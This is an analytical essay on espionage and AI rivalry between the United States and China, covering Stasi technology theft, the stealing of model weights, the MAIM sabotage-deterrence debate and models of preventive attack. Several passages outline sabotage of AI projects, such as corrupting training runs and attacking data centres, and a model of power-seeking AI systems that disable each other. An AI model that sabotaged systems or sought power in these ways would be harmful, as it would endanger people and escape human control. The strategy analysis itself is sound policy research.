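An extra stolen item narrowed the gap twelve times as much in the industries that were nearly level as in those furthest behind. The published article confirms the pattern. Its explanation is that engineers in a nearly level industry could understand what they received and use it in their own production, while engineers far behind often could not. Economists call this ability absorptive capacity. Earlier studies of ordinary research spending had found larger returns further from the frontier. This suggests that stolen knowledge may be harder to use than knowledge a country develops itself, because a thief can't ask the inventor for help.

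The table exaggerates the difference in one respect, because it leaves out how many items each industry received. By the appendix's figures, the industries with the smallest gaps were mostly energy and water, petroleum, mining, and food and tobacco. The Stasi delivered only about 0.2 items per million euros of output in these industries, compared with 5.3 in electronics. At 0.388 per item, the total effect in a typical industry in this group was about 0.08. If the last group's estimate of 0.032 per item applies to electronics, the total effect there was about 0.17, though that is very uncertain. The total effect may therefore have been larger in a distant industry, even though each item was worth less there. Each group also contains only a few industries, which differed in more than their distance from West Germany.

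East German productivity in energy and water was higher than West Germany's on this measure, yet these industries were in the group that gained most from each item. An industry can match its rival's overall productivity and still lack particular methods, which the term k represents in the payoff rule.

For industries that were behind, the result suggests a change to the rule's delivery time, which so far did not depend on the gap. A thief further behind needs longer to put stolen technology to use, since it must first learn or build what the victim already had. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that

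delivery time = 1 + gap² ÷ 24

with everything in months. A follower 6 months behind needs 2.5 months and saves 3.5. One that is 12 months behind needs 7 months and saves 5. At 18 months the saving falls back to 3.5, and at 24 months it disappears because the thief could catch up just as fast by its own work. Theft is then most valuable to a follower at a middle distance. This would also help explain Akoto's finding that similar countries spy on each other more.

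Electronics shows the limits of theft against a fast-moving leader. By 1970 East German engineers had taken apart and copied more than a dozen Western computers, including the IBM 360, and by 1973 the Dresden company Robotron was building 80 to 100 computers a year. But the West German advantage in computers and electronics still grew from 376% in 1972 to 416% in 1989. Glitz and Meyersson estimated in a simulation that it would have reached 562% without spying, but they assumed the same return per item of stolen information in every industry. If stolen information was less useful in industries that were far behind, as their other result suggests, they probably overstated how much it helped electronics.

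Some historians are more sceptical about the programme as a whole. According to Georgia Tech, Kristie Macrakis, who spent over a decade studying Stasi databases, welcomed the numbers. But she has argued that East German industrial espionage was ultimately a failure, and that the secrecy spying required clashed with the openness science needs. Zatlin, in *Out of Sight*, used the career of Gerhardt Ronneberger, one of East Germany's most capable spies, to argue that the Stasi was better at observing than at interpreting what it saw. These criticisms are compatible with a modest gain in productivity, since a country can benefit from theft and still fail to catch up.

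*Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026), a study of theft from American companies, also suggests that thieves gain less than their victims lose. It covers 164 publicly known incidents, 80% of which benefited China. Victims' revenue and research spending fell by about 40% within five years, while companies that thieves tried and failed to steal from saw no such fall. American exports in the affected industries also dropped by 40% over a decade, but Kao and Tadepalli found no evidence that Chinese exporters won the lost market share. Chinese companies may not have been able to make full use of what they took, or they may have used it to sell more at home, which export figures would not show.

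### Whether spying displaced research

Glitz and Meyersson also found that East German industries applied for fewer patents after receiving more stolen information. Each extra item per million euros of output was associated with 0.115 fewer applications over the following three years, compared with an average of 0.313. West German patenting did not change. In the 2017 simulation, if East Germany had not spied, the research it did instead would have made up for about a quarter of its loss.

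This is weaker evidence than the productivity result. The estimate narrowly misses the usual significance threshold in the small-sample test, and the published article's abstract does not mention it. Patents are also an awkward measure of research in a country that steals, because an engineer who improves a stolen design has good reason not to describe it in a patent. But Meyersson considered the displacement important. In a Science article quoted by OODA Loop, he called espionage "a way to keep up" and not a way to become a world leader.

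### The borrowed Lunik

The Soviet Union was much more closed than the United States, but in the late 1950s it was ahead in parts of the space race. Between late 1959 and 1960, it sent an exhibition abroad that included the upper stage of a Lunik, one of its Moon rockets, according to Popular Science's *The CIA's Bold Kidnapping of a Soviet Spacecraft*. Analysts in Washington suspected the Lunik was a real vehicle, not a model.

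Finer's *The Kidnapping of the Lunik* describes how the CIA confirmed this after one show closed, then arranged a second inspection. CIA officers stopped the truck carrying the crate to a railway yard, put the driver in a hotel for the night and took the Lunik to a rented salvage yard. Four specialists climbed in through the roof of the crate, removed about 130 bolts and photographed the markings inside. They had to cut a wire with a Soviet seal, but colleagues replaced the seal with a copy before morning, and the Soviets apparently never noticed.

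This operation shows an open society taking a closed rival's technology when the rival was ahead. But the engine was missing, and the published findings are who made the vehicle and its parts, and that it was the fifth one built. Like the NSA at Huawei, the CIA seems to have been assessing a rival more than trying to copy it. A single operation, remembered because it was so daring, is very weak evidence of how often the United States stole or whether it would have stolen less from a weaker rival.

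### Model weights and algorithmic secrets

Glitz and Meyersson warn that East Germany was unusual. It had a planned economy, an embargo blocked much of its legal access to technology, and it relied mostly on human spies rather than hacking. They still expect stolen information to raise productivity in a similar way today, especially in countries with strong central governments. Whether this holds for AI depends on what the thief takes.

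Using stolen model weights takes much less absorptive capacity than using a stolen chip design. A follower two years behind could run them almost as soon as one six months behind, provided both had suitable chips and competent engineers. The delivery time then hardly grows with the gap, so the original rule fits well and the theft is worth more to the follower that is further behind. The advantage may not last, however. East Germany copied the IBM 360 but did not keep pace with later computers, and a laboratory that can run a stolen model may not be able to build its successor.

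Algorithmic secrets are more like the Stasi's technical documents, because their value depends on what the thief already knows how to do. A laboratory that already trains large models can use a stolen method, but one several years behind may not know which of its other methods it must change first. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot are close enough to the frontier to use most of what they could steal, so this limit matters less for them than for countries with weaker laboratories. American methods would still have value to them as the gap narrowed, because a skilled follower can use a single missing method straight away.

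Stolen weights could also make stolen methods easier to use. A strong model can write code, explain research and help run experiments, so a laboratory that stole one could make up for some of the skill it lacked. East German engineers had no such help with the documents they received. If models become good enough at research, being far behind may no longer limit what a laboratory can use from its thefts, as long as it has the chips to run the models.

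## Who would strike, the leader or the follower

A follower that can neither steal the leader's best model nor build its own in time might try to disable the leader's project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argued that rivals able to sabotage each other's AI projects would deter each other from racing for dominance, which could keep the peace. In the usual version of this idea, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the follower strikes the leader. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, found war unlikely, but more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on advanced AI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

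### How sabotage would deter a race

Hendrycks and colleagues are mainly concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If only one state had it, that state might develop weapons its rivals couldn't counter, and might even overcome their nuclear deterrents. It might also lose control of the AI, which would endanger its rivals too. A rival therefore has reason to act before the project succeeds, whatever the leader promises.

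In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their own successors. They distinguish this from the AI-assisted research that laboratories already do. They fear that a recursion could turn a small lead into one that nobody could close.

A saboteur would start with quiet methods, such as hacking a training run so that the finished model performs badly. If these failed, it could openly attack data centres or their power supply, and bomb them as a last resort. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder in which spying on the project comes before any of these steps. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* also lists hiring criminals to cut fibre-optic cables, killing leading researchers, and exploding a nuclear weapon high above the target country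 to destroy its electronics. He thinks the more extreme steps are far less likely than the cyberattacks.

MAIM deters states from racing by making the race itself likely to fail, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation. The threat of sabotage can make racing less attractive even if nobody retaliates or knows who carried it out. Hendrycks and Khoja consider today's projects vulnerable enough for this to work, because the largest data centres are too big and hot to put underground easily and most laboratories have lax security.

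Delaney divides the argument into three steps and estimates how likely each is if the previous ones hold. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. He then gives a 60% chance that China would set American development back by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war:

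0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

These are personal judgments. The last two steps also affect each other, since China would be less likely to attack if it expected a fierce response. Delaney assumes an American lead for simplicity and notes that the same logic could apply with the roles reversed. He also thinks Russia may have more reason than China to strike, because Russia can't otherwise compete in AI.

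### Objections to MAIM

In an early RAND critique, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted that the threat was credible. Mazarr later wrote in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state could do a lot of damage with much less, for example by blocking the fragile supply chains for advanced chips for months or years. The two sides are partly discussing different attacks. Destroying a country's whole AI industry might take hundreds of missiles, while ruining one training run might take a few skilled hackers. The smaller attack is much more credible, but the victim could restart the run, so the delay may be too short to deter anyone.

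Rehman and colleagues also argued that even a credible threat might not work. Stopping an AI programme leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to sabotage, so the state might as well carry on. If sabotage would succeed 70% of the time, a state that races still has a 30% chance of success, which it would give up by stopping. To deter it, the threat must make racing and failing considerably worse than not racing.

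Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would. A state that raced anyway would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research, and its rivals could keep escalating. The state might also choose less alarming methods if it knew that an intelligence recursion was especially likely to provoke an attack. This answer is reasonable for a state that expects to do fairly well without superintelligence, but weaker for one that thinks its rival will build superintelligence first if it stops.

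Another objection is that nobody knows what would trigger a strike. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where the trigger is a nuclear attack. In *Refining MAIM*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) compared MAIM with standard conditions for deterrence, including a clearly communicated red line, and concluded that it fell short.

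Hendrycks and Khoja think that an intelligence recursion is a usable red line and that vaguer red lines can also deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They have not said exactly how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. But a blackout is sudden and everyone notices it, whereas a laboratory can hand its research over to AI gradually. Delaney points out that a leader could do this deliberately, so that no single step seemed worth a war.

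A recursion might also finish before a rival could stop it. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks it could take only days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years. If Abecassis is right, a rival would have to strike before the recursion started, while still much less sure of the danger.

It would also need good intelligence. Arnold (2025) argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that a rival's progress is harder to observe than MAIM assumes. Rehman and colleagues feared that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, which could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but attribute it to the race for superintelligence, not to MAIM. To reduce the danger, they propose data centre inspections and regular talks.

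States would be afraid of each other's projects even without MAIM. But a policy of striking when a rival gets too close gives armed forces standing plans to act on that fear, even when it is mistaken. Openness affects the risk of a mistaken strike as well as the risk of theft. A follower can judge the progress of American laboratories fairly well from the models they sell, but not from those they keep to themselves.

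### When a leader would start a war

Burdette and Demelash studied artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. That is a lower standard than superintelligence. RAND later published their working paper as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

A state makes a preventive attack when it expects to be weaker later and thinks force can stop that. In the newsletter *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025) quotes the four variables that Burdette and Demelash think matter most: the expected shift in power, how well a preventive strategy would work, what it would cost, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable. Burdette and Demelash also count excessive demands from a stronger rival as conflict.

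Burdette and Demelash considered three scenarios in which these pressures might lead to a preventive attack. Their main finding compares trying to prevent a monopoly with trying to preserve one. The table applies their variables to both cases.

| Variable | Follower attacking to prevent a monopoly | Leader attacking to preserve one |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in power | Has to guess what the rival's AGI will do | Has seen what its own AGI can do |
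| Chance that force works | Faces a rival whose AI may already help defend it | May have better AI to attack with |
| Cost | Retaliation from a rival that may soon be much stronger | Retaliation with the follower's existing weapons, including nuclear ones |
| Inevitability of conflict | High if it expects the leader to dominate it | Lower if it trusts its own strength to deter the follower |

The first two rows favour an attack by the leader, and the last favours one by the follower. An attack could be ruinous for both, which helps explain why the overall probability of one is low. A leader also has more time to decide because it already has AGI, while a follower has to act before it can be certain the leader's project will succeed.

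The finding contradicts MAIM less directly than it first seems to, because Hendrycks and colleagues include in MAIM quiet sabotage that might never lead to war, while Burdette and Demelash write about war. A follower may therefore be more likely to corrupt a training run, and a leader more likely to start bombing. The larger disagreement is about how often states would go beyond sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja consider escalation unavoidable if states are rational and nobody introduces cooperative measures.

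The risk of a preventive attack depends strongly on what leaders believe about AGI. According to the passage Clark quotes, the risk is highest if they expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first-mover's advantage to last. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind can hope to catch up.

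A RAND exercise offers some support. Participants advised the US government on an imagined AGI crisis, and *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that those who thought AGI gave an advantage to whoever had it first wanted a more aggressive response. But an aggressive response needn't be military, and people in an exercise don't bear the consequences of a war.

RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* ("Geopolitical risks in a race towards artificial general intelligence") considers both a state about to lose the race and one defending a lead it has just won. Not knowing what AGI will do could make the leaders of either state desperate to act, or it could discourage them from taking a great risk over a danger they can't measure. Mazarr thought that neither Washington nor Beijing yet saw strategic defeat approaching. American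 officials assumed they could stay ahead, and most Chinese experts saw the competition as gradual.

### The American debate about China's bomb

In 1963 and 1964, American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear programme before it could produce a bomb, an episode Hendrycks and colleagues mention in passing. The United States had thousands of nuclear weapons and China had none, so the leader was considering force to keep a follower from catching up even slightly.

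The prospect of a Chinese bomb alarmed President John F. Kennedy. In July 1963 he told Averell Harriman, his negotiator in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. American planners also considered conventional air raids and sending in saboteurs from Taiwan.

In an April 1964 study, Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued against attacking China's nuclear programme. He thought a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the political damage and military risks of an attack. China would remain far weaker than the United States and could expect devastating retaliation if it used the bomb. An attack would at best delay the programme by a few years, and it might miss plants that American intelligence had not found.

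On 15 September, President Lyndon Johnson and his senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than make an unprovoked attack alone. They did not rule out attacking the nuclear sites if war with China broke out for other reasons, or acting jointly with the Soviet Union. When the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador ten days later, the ambassador treated a Chinese bomb as certain.

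China tested its first nuclear bomb on 16 October 1964. In August, American intelligence analysts had judged a test before the end of the year unlikely. They had also expected the bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium. They made both mistakes even though the United States could photograph Chinese sites from space. An AI project would be harder to assess, because satellite photographs of a data centre don't show what its computers are doing.

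The case for attacking was weak on Burdette and Demelash's variables. The expected shift in power was small, force would probably have bought only a delay, an attack could have started a war with China, and American officials did not think such a war was inevitable. A leader with AGI might expect a larger shift. If it believed AGI would let China overtake it within months, Robert Johnson's main argument for restraint would no longer apply. Personality may also have mattered, since Kennedy seems to have been more inclined to act than Lyndon Johnson.

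### Attack time, defence time and lag

The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein worked out when the first mover would prevail in a contest between two powerful AI systems. Attack time is how long a system needs to plan and carry out an attack, and defence time is how long its rival needs to prepare against one. Lag is how far the second system is behind the first. The first system wins if

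attack time < lag + defence time

The lag appears on the right because the second system can't start preparing its defence until it exists. The time each system takes to become powerful doesn't matter, as long as it is the same for both.

Suppose an attack takes 5 months to prepare and a defence takes 3. If the second system starts 6 months after the first, its defence is ready in month 9, but the attack comes in month 5, so the first system wins. If both start at the same time, the defence is ready in month 3 and the attack fails. But if an attack took only 2 months, the attacker would win even without a head start.

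The second system could also attack, but it would have to be ready before the first had finished its defence:

attack time + lag < defence time

With the original numbers and the 6-month lag, the follower's attack would come in month 11, eight months too late. The lag therefore helps the leader both attack and defend. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also considered what each system would gain or lose by attacking. They expected that the leader would attack in most cases unless failure carried a substantial penalty, and that the follower would usually hold back because the leader might attack first.

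The model describes AI systems that seek power and can permanently disable each other, and applying it directly to the United States and China would be a mistake. Both countries already have nuclear weapons, so neither has to wait for advanced AI to defend itself. An attack that failed to disable those weapons could also provoke nuclear retaliation. The condition would matter for states mainly if AI made it possible to neutralise a nuclear arsenal. Delaney thinks that would be very difficult, possibly even for an early superintelligence.

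Under MAIM, the follower also doesn't need superintelligence to strike. It can use the hackers and missiles it has today, before the leader's project is finished, and it only needs to delay that project. The lag that handicaps the second system in the model gives a follower state its reason to attack early.

### Theft as a substitute for striking

A follower that expects to steal the leader's best model has less to fear from the leader's progress. Delaney argues that if the follower can still steal weights deep into an intelligence explosion, when AI is rapidly improving AI, the leader may never get far enough ahead to make an attack necessary. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly argue that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals or stealing their best models.

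A simple rule, again with invented numbers, shows how the two choices interact. A follower strikes if

q × (1 − p) × D > R

where D is the harm it expects if the leader gets far ahead, p is the chance that it can steal the result in time, q is the chance that a strike stops the leader, and R is the cost of striking, including retaliation. It assumes that a successful theft removes all of the harm. Suppose D is 100 and R is 25.

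| Leader's security | Chance of theft (p) | Chance that a strike works (q) | Gain from striking | Does the follower strike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.6 | 0.5 | 20 | No |
| Better against theft only | 0.2 | 0.5 | 40 | Yes |
| Better against theft and sabotage | 0.2 | 0.25 | 20 | No |

In the second row, better security makes the leader safer from theft but more likely to be attacked, because the follower no longer expects to share in the leader's progress and sabotage is as easy as before.

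Stealing a model may also help the follower less than the rule assumes. Delaney notes that China's shortage of computing power could keep it from competing with the United States even if it had the same models. If theft removed only half the harm, then in the first row the gain from striking would rise from 20 to 35, and the follower would strike despite the leader's weak security. Limits on chip exports could therefore make theft a less effective substitute for an attack. They would also slow the follower's research, which might make it feel even more threatened.

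One of the main disagreements between MAIM's supporters and its critics is whether leaders should harden their projects. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that security strong enough to keep out a superpower would raise the risk of escalation. Delaney goes further and says that one policy people who prefer MAIM to an American race might recommend is leaving out SL5, RAND's highest security level. Rivals could then see what a project was doing and stop it by hacking instead of bombing.

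Several RAND researchers recommend the opposite. Clark quotes RAND's advice to build dispersed, hardened data centres with spare capacity, so that no single attack could stop AGI development. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want an AI industry that can withstand an attack, and defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons. Mazarr would also have the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that neither side faces a single moment when it must strike or lose. That expectation would be much less reliable if AI began to speed up its own development sharply.

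The last row of the table supports the RAND view, provided the leader protects its models against sabotage as well as theft. The two kinds of protection overlap, since an intruder who can copy a model's weights can often alter them too. Missiles would remain an option, but using them against a nuclear-armed leader would make R far higher, so most followers would probably decide against it. The most dangerous time may be while the leader is still putting these protections in place. New data centres take years to build, and a follower that sees it will soon be unable to steal or sabotage the models might act while it still can.

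Theft also affects the leader's decision. With the earlier figures of a 7-month lead and a 3-month delivery time, the leader would have the model to itself for 3 months instead of 7 if a thief took it as soon as it was finished. A leader that expects this has less to gain from racing and less reason to fight a war over a monopoly it will soon lose anyway.

A theft that the leader discovers in time could have the opposite effect. If the leader found out after one month, it would have two months to stop the thief from using the model. An attack to do so would be meant to preserve a monopoly, the kind of attack Burdette and Demelash consider relatively more likely. Theft also strengthens the follower very quickly, one of the conditions they associate with preventive attacks.

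Destroying the stolen copy would be difficult, however, because a thief can make backups within days and the leader could rarely be sure it had found them all. So it would have to attack the data centres that could run the model, which the follower also uses for its own AI and perhaps its armed forces. If the thief had taken an algorithmic secret instead, there might be no file to destroy.

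## How the incentives change if China leads or the two sides draw level

The United States has led in AI for as long as its developers have complained of theft, so evidence about the effects of a Chinese lead has to come from forecasts and models. The fullest published forecast is *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario. It estimates how hard it will be to steal from the leading American and Chinese developers up to December 2027. China never takes the lead in the scenario, but a theft brings it within two or three months of the United States, which is close to parity.

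### The AI 2027 security forecast

Dean splits RAND's five security levels into one scale for model weights and another for algorithmic secrets. A developer reaches a given level for weights if it has a 95% chance of stopping the matching class of attacker from stealing its best model within two months. To reach the same level for secrets, it must keep that attacker from getting more than a tenth of the most useful ten kilobytes (a few pages) of the past month's research findings.

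| Date | American weights | Chinese weights | American secrets | Chinese secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| December 2025 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| December 2026 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| April 2027 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| August 2027 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| December 2027 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

In this forecast, the Chinese developer guards its weights less well than the American one until 2026, and its methods less well until mid-2027, yet China is still the side that steals. Dean therefore attributes the direction of theft to who is ahead, but he assumes this in the scenario and did not test it.

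He expects China to stay open while it is behind. Chinese developers that publish their models and quickly follow American work have little reason to pay for strong security. A follower about six months behind is unlikely to discover much that would help the leader, and Chinese companies benefit by learning from one another. They would start to hide their methods only near the frontier, when their discoveries might help the United States.

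Dean expects China to guard its weights earlier, from mid-2026, mainly because it fears that American hackers will sabotage its AI programme. American developers reach the same level of security that year because their models have begun to speed up AI research, which makes a six-month lead more valuable.

In early 2027, China steals the best American model. The American government finds out within a month and helps the company improve its security. The theft has brought China close to the frontier, so it now has methods worth hiding and expects more sabotage. It tightens its own security by separating its research teams and watching employees closely, and by August it protects its methods better than the American company does.

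The American response is less certain than the scenario suggests. Ten people polled at an online forecasting session in January 2025 gave a 46.9% chance that the US government would discover such a theft within a month. If the government learned that China had stolen a model that was very good at hacking, they gave a 32.8% chance that it would urgently raise security to SL5 within six months. Dean allows a year for that upgrade.

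The scenario contains only one theft of weights. One of its writers later called this choice a toss-up, explaining that better American security would make a second theft much harder and that China, by then only two or three months behind, would gain little from it. The payoff rule also gives little reason for a second theft. In the scenario, the American company closes many of its fast internet connections, so copying another model the same way would take over three months. That is longer than the gap, so the thief would gain only k, the months saved by learning what only the other side knows. If k is one month and the chance of success has fallen to 0.2, the payoff is 0.2 × 1 − 0.5 = −$0.3 billion.

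Someone who commented on the scenario's drafts disagrees and thinks China would probably have stolen from a later model as well. Limits on uploads give less protection if a thief can transfer a model's most valuable training into a smaller model and take only that. This objection is plausible because a smaller file could bring delivery time back below the length of the gap.

Dean's poll also suggests that American laboratories are easier to infiltrate. Participants gave a 51% chance that 200 top researchers in an American government project would include at least one foreign spy or coerced person, even if the government had chosen them to avoid this. They gave 31.7% for a Chinese project. If every researcher were equally and independently likely to be compromised, these figures would mean that about one in 280 researchers was compromised in the American project and one in 520 in the Chinese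 one. But ten guesses are weak evidence, and few people outside China know how its laboratories vet their staff. Dean doesn't assume that only China recruits insiders, and his estimates for December 2025 put ten compromised employees in each country's leading company.

### Which predictions have held

Early in 2026 AI Futures, the group behind the scenario, graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). Revenue had grown slightly faster than predicted, and computing power had mostly kept up. The group did not grade the security levels.

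Progress has sped up since then. In Dean's figures, AI doubles the speed of the leading American company's research by December 2026. In November, the AI evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers this several months ahead of the scenario. The two doublings aren't quite the same, since METR attributed only part of the acceleration to AI.

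The predictions about China have a mixed record. Chinese models were still about half a year behind by Lohn's estimate, and companies such as Moonshot kept publishing their weights, as Dean expected. But Beijing drafted export controls on AI models before Chinese developers had reached the frontier. In AI 2027, China sends all its new AI chips to one enormous data centre, and Dean expected Chinese companies to start merging into a national project around mid-2026. In late 2026 Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek were still releasing competing models, and there was no public sign of a merger.

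Security is harder to check. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most frontier laboratories were between SL2 and SL3, which is consistent with Dean's estimate for that year. But there is little public evidence on whether any of them has since reached the level Dean forecast for December 2026.

The scenario predicted that the best American company would be three to nine months ahead of its domestic rivals, but AI Futures found a lead of no more than two months. A thief can therefore choose among several nearly equal targets. If three laboratories each had a 70% chance of stopping an attempt, and their defences failed independently, a thief that tried all three would have about a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of succeeding at least once. The same would apply in China unless its laboratories merged.

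### The payoff rule when the leader changes

The rule from the earlier examples can show what a Chinese lead would do. A month of progress is again worth $1 billion, an attempt costs $0.5 billion, delivery takes three months and k is one month. Suppose that an attempt succeeds with probability 0.6 against an American laboratory and 0.3 against a Chinese one, a somewhat larger difference than in Dean's poll about spies. When the United States is seven months ahead, the payoffs in billions of dollars are

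China steals: 0.6 × (7 − 3 + 1) − 0.5 = 2.5

United States steals: 0.3 × (0 + 1) − 0.5 = −0.2

The table repeats the calculation for parity and for a Chinese lead. The last column removes the difference in security by giving American thieves the same 0.6 chance of success as Chinese thieves.

| State of the race | China steals (p = 0.6) | US steals (p = 0.3) | US steals (p = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
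| US ahead by 7 months | $2.5 billion | −$0.2 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Parity | $0.1 billion | −$0.2 billion | $0.1 billion |
| China ahead by 7 months | $0.1 billion | $1.0 billion | $2.5 billion |

If China took the lead, America would become the side with more to gain from stealing, whether or not the two countries were equally well guarded. A trailing America would gain exactly as much as a trailing China if security were equal, but less than half as much if Chinese laboratories were better guarded.

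Close to parity, though, security can decide the direction. Stealing pays for the United States only if

0.3 × (gap − 3 + 1) > 0.5

which requires a gap of about 3.7 months. China could therefore be three months ahead and still be the only side for which theft paid. That payoff would be just $0.1 billion, so a small rise in the cost of an attempt would remove it. A historian who looked only at such a period might conclude that position didn't matter, when the lead had simply been too small to outweigh the difference in security.

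Very strong Chinese security could also keep theft from reversing direction at a seven-month gap, if it pushed the chance of a successful theft below the 0.1 calculated earlier for an American leader. Americans would then want Chinese technology just as much, but would have to get it by means other than theft.

### Why theft could become mutual at parity

At parity there is no gap to close, so the payoff from theft depends almost entirely on k, the amount of work it saves. Theft from an American laboratory still pays if it saves about 25 days of work, while theft from a better-guarded Chinese one must save about 50. If k rises from one month to two, China's payoff is $0.7 billion and America's is $0.1 billion, so both have reason to steal. At three months, the payoffs are $1.3 billion and $0.4 billion.

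Two countries could well have a large k at parity. Chinese developers have had to work with fewer advanced chips, so they may know more about using chips efficiently. American developers have run larger experiments and may know more about which methods still work at large scale. If these differences persisted, each side would still have a lot to learn from the other even when their overall performance was equal.

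Published weights can make much of this theft unnecessary. Suppose China is seven months ahead but publishes each model a month after finishing it. An American laboratory can download the model, which effectively reduces the gap to one month. Stealing a newer model would then take longer than waiting for its release. The payoff from theft would fall from $1.0 billion to −$0.2 billion, because too little of k would remain to justify an attempt. If China instead waited six months before publishing, theft would still be worth $0.7 billion.

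Any American interest in stealing would therefore depend on whether China kept publishing quickly once it led. Beijing's draft controls would still allow that, since they give open releases an automatic licence. If Dean is right that China would become secretive near the frontier, its position and its openness would change together. Americans would then have more reason to steal, both because Chinese technology was better and because they could no longer download it.

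### Stealing, hardening and striking

| | United States ahead | Parity | China ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing | China gains most. American agencies mainly want warning of Chinese progress and individual methods. | Both want methods they lack. China is likelier to try because American laboratories are easier to enter. | The United States gains most if the gap is large enough to outweigh stronger Chinese security. |
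| Hardening | American developers have the most to protect. China mainly fears sabotage. | Each has less to lose from one theft and may resist anything that slows research. | China has more reason to hide methods and delay releases. American developers still need protection from sabotage. |
| Striking | China may try sabotage if it can neither steal nor catch up. The United States may attack to keep a monopoly. | Neither needs to strike at once, but each may fear a sudden breakthrough by the other. | The United States may try sabotage. China may attack to keep a monopoly. |

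A rough calculation explains the entries on hardening. It assumes that the victim of a successful theft loses as much as the thief gains, and that a laboratory can cut the chance of theft from 0.6 to 0.2 by giving up research worth $0.5 billion. A leader seven months ahead would lose $5 billion to a theft, so hardening would reduce its expected loss by 0.4 × $5 billion = $2.0 billion, more than the value of the research it gives up. At parity a theft would take only $1 billion, and the reduction of 0.4 × $1 billion = $0.4 billion would not justify hardening. A research delay may also hurt more at parity, where a few weeks can decide who goes ahead.

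This calculation covers only theft. A laboratory may also harden its security because it fears sabotage, even when it has nothing its rival would want to copy. In Dean's forecast, China starts guarding its weights for this reason while it is still behind. Laboratories at parity should also expect one of them to pull ahead eventually, and strong security takes longer to build than a short lead may last. A cautious laboratory might therefore start hardening before this calculation would justify it.

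Under the sabotage rule and values from the previous section, a trailing China that can steal with probability 0.6 would gain 20 from a strike and lose 25, so it holds back. A trailing United States that can steal with probability only 0.3 would gain 0.5 × 0.7 × 100 = 35 and lose the same 25, so it strikes. On these numbers, a Chinese lead would be more dangerous than an American one, because China's better security would leave the follower with fewer alternatives to an attack.

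But that result assumes a strike is equally likely to work against either country. If China's stronger AI helped defend its data centres and cut the chance of a successful strike from 0.5 to 0.3, America's gain would fall to 21 and America too would hold back. Dean expects the leader to be much better at sabotage for a similar reason. In his forecast, by December 2027 American cyberattacks slow Chinese AI research by 40%, while Chinese attacks slow American research by only 5%. If China led, those figures might be reversed. One of the scenario's writers has conceded that the balance between cyber attack and defence was very uncertain, and that an advantage for attackers could have changed the story a lot.

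Simulated races also suggest that losing can lead to violence. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games held between 2020 and 2024 in which players represented governments and AI companies. Theft of weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events. Players often split into American and Chinese blocs, and the losing bloc often used military action to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Teams often reached the most powerful AI at the same time, so parity may be more common than people assume when they talk of a single winner. But like RAND's crisis exercise, the games are better evidence of which options people consider than of how often governments would choose them.

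### Better security and the incentive to race

Improving security can encourage racing because it makes winning worth more. In the previous section's example, an immediate theft cut a leader's exclusive use of its model from seven months to three. Allowing for the chance that the theft fails, the expected length of the monopoly is

7 − 0.6 × 4 = 4.6 months when theft succeeds with probability 0.6

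7 − 0.2 × 4 = 6.2 months when it succeeds with probability 0.2

Better security therefore makes the leader's monopoly about a third longer. It also makes losing worse by the same amount, because the follower waits longer for an equivalent model. Both sides then have more reason to put money and staff into arriving first and to spend less time on safety.

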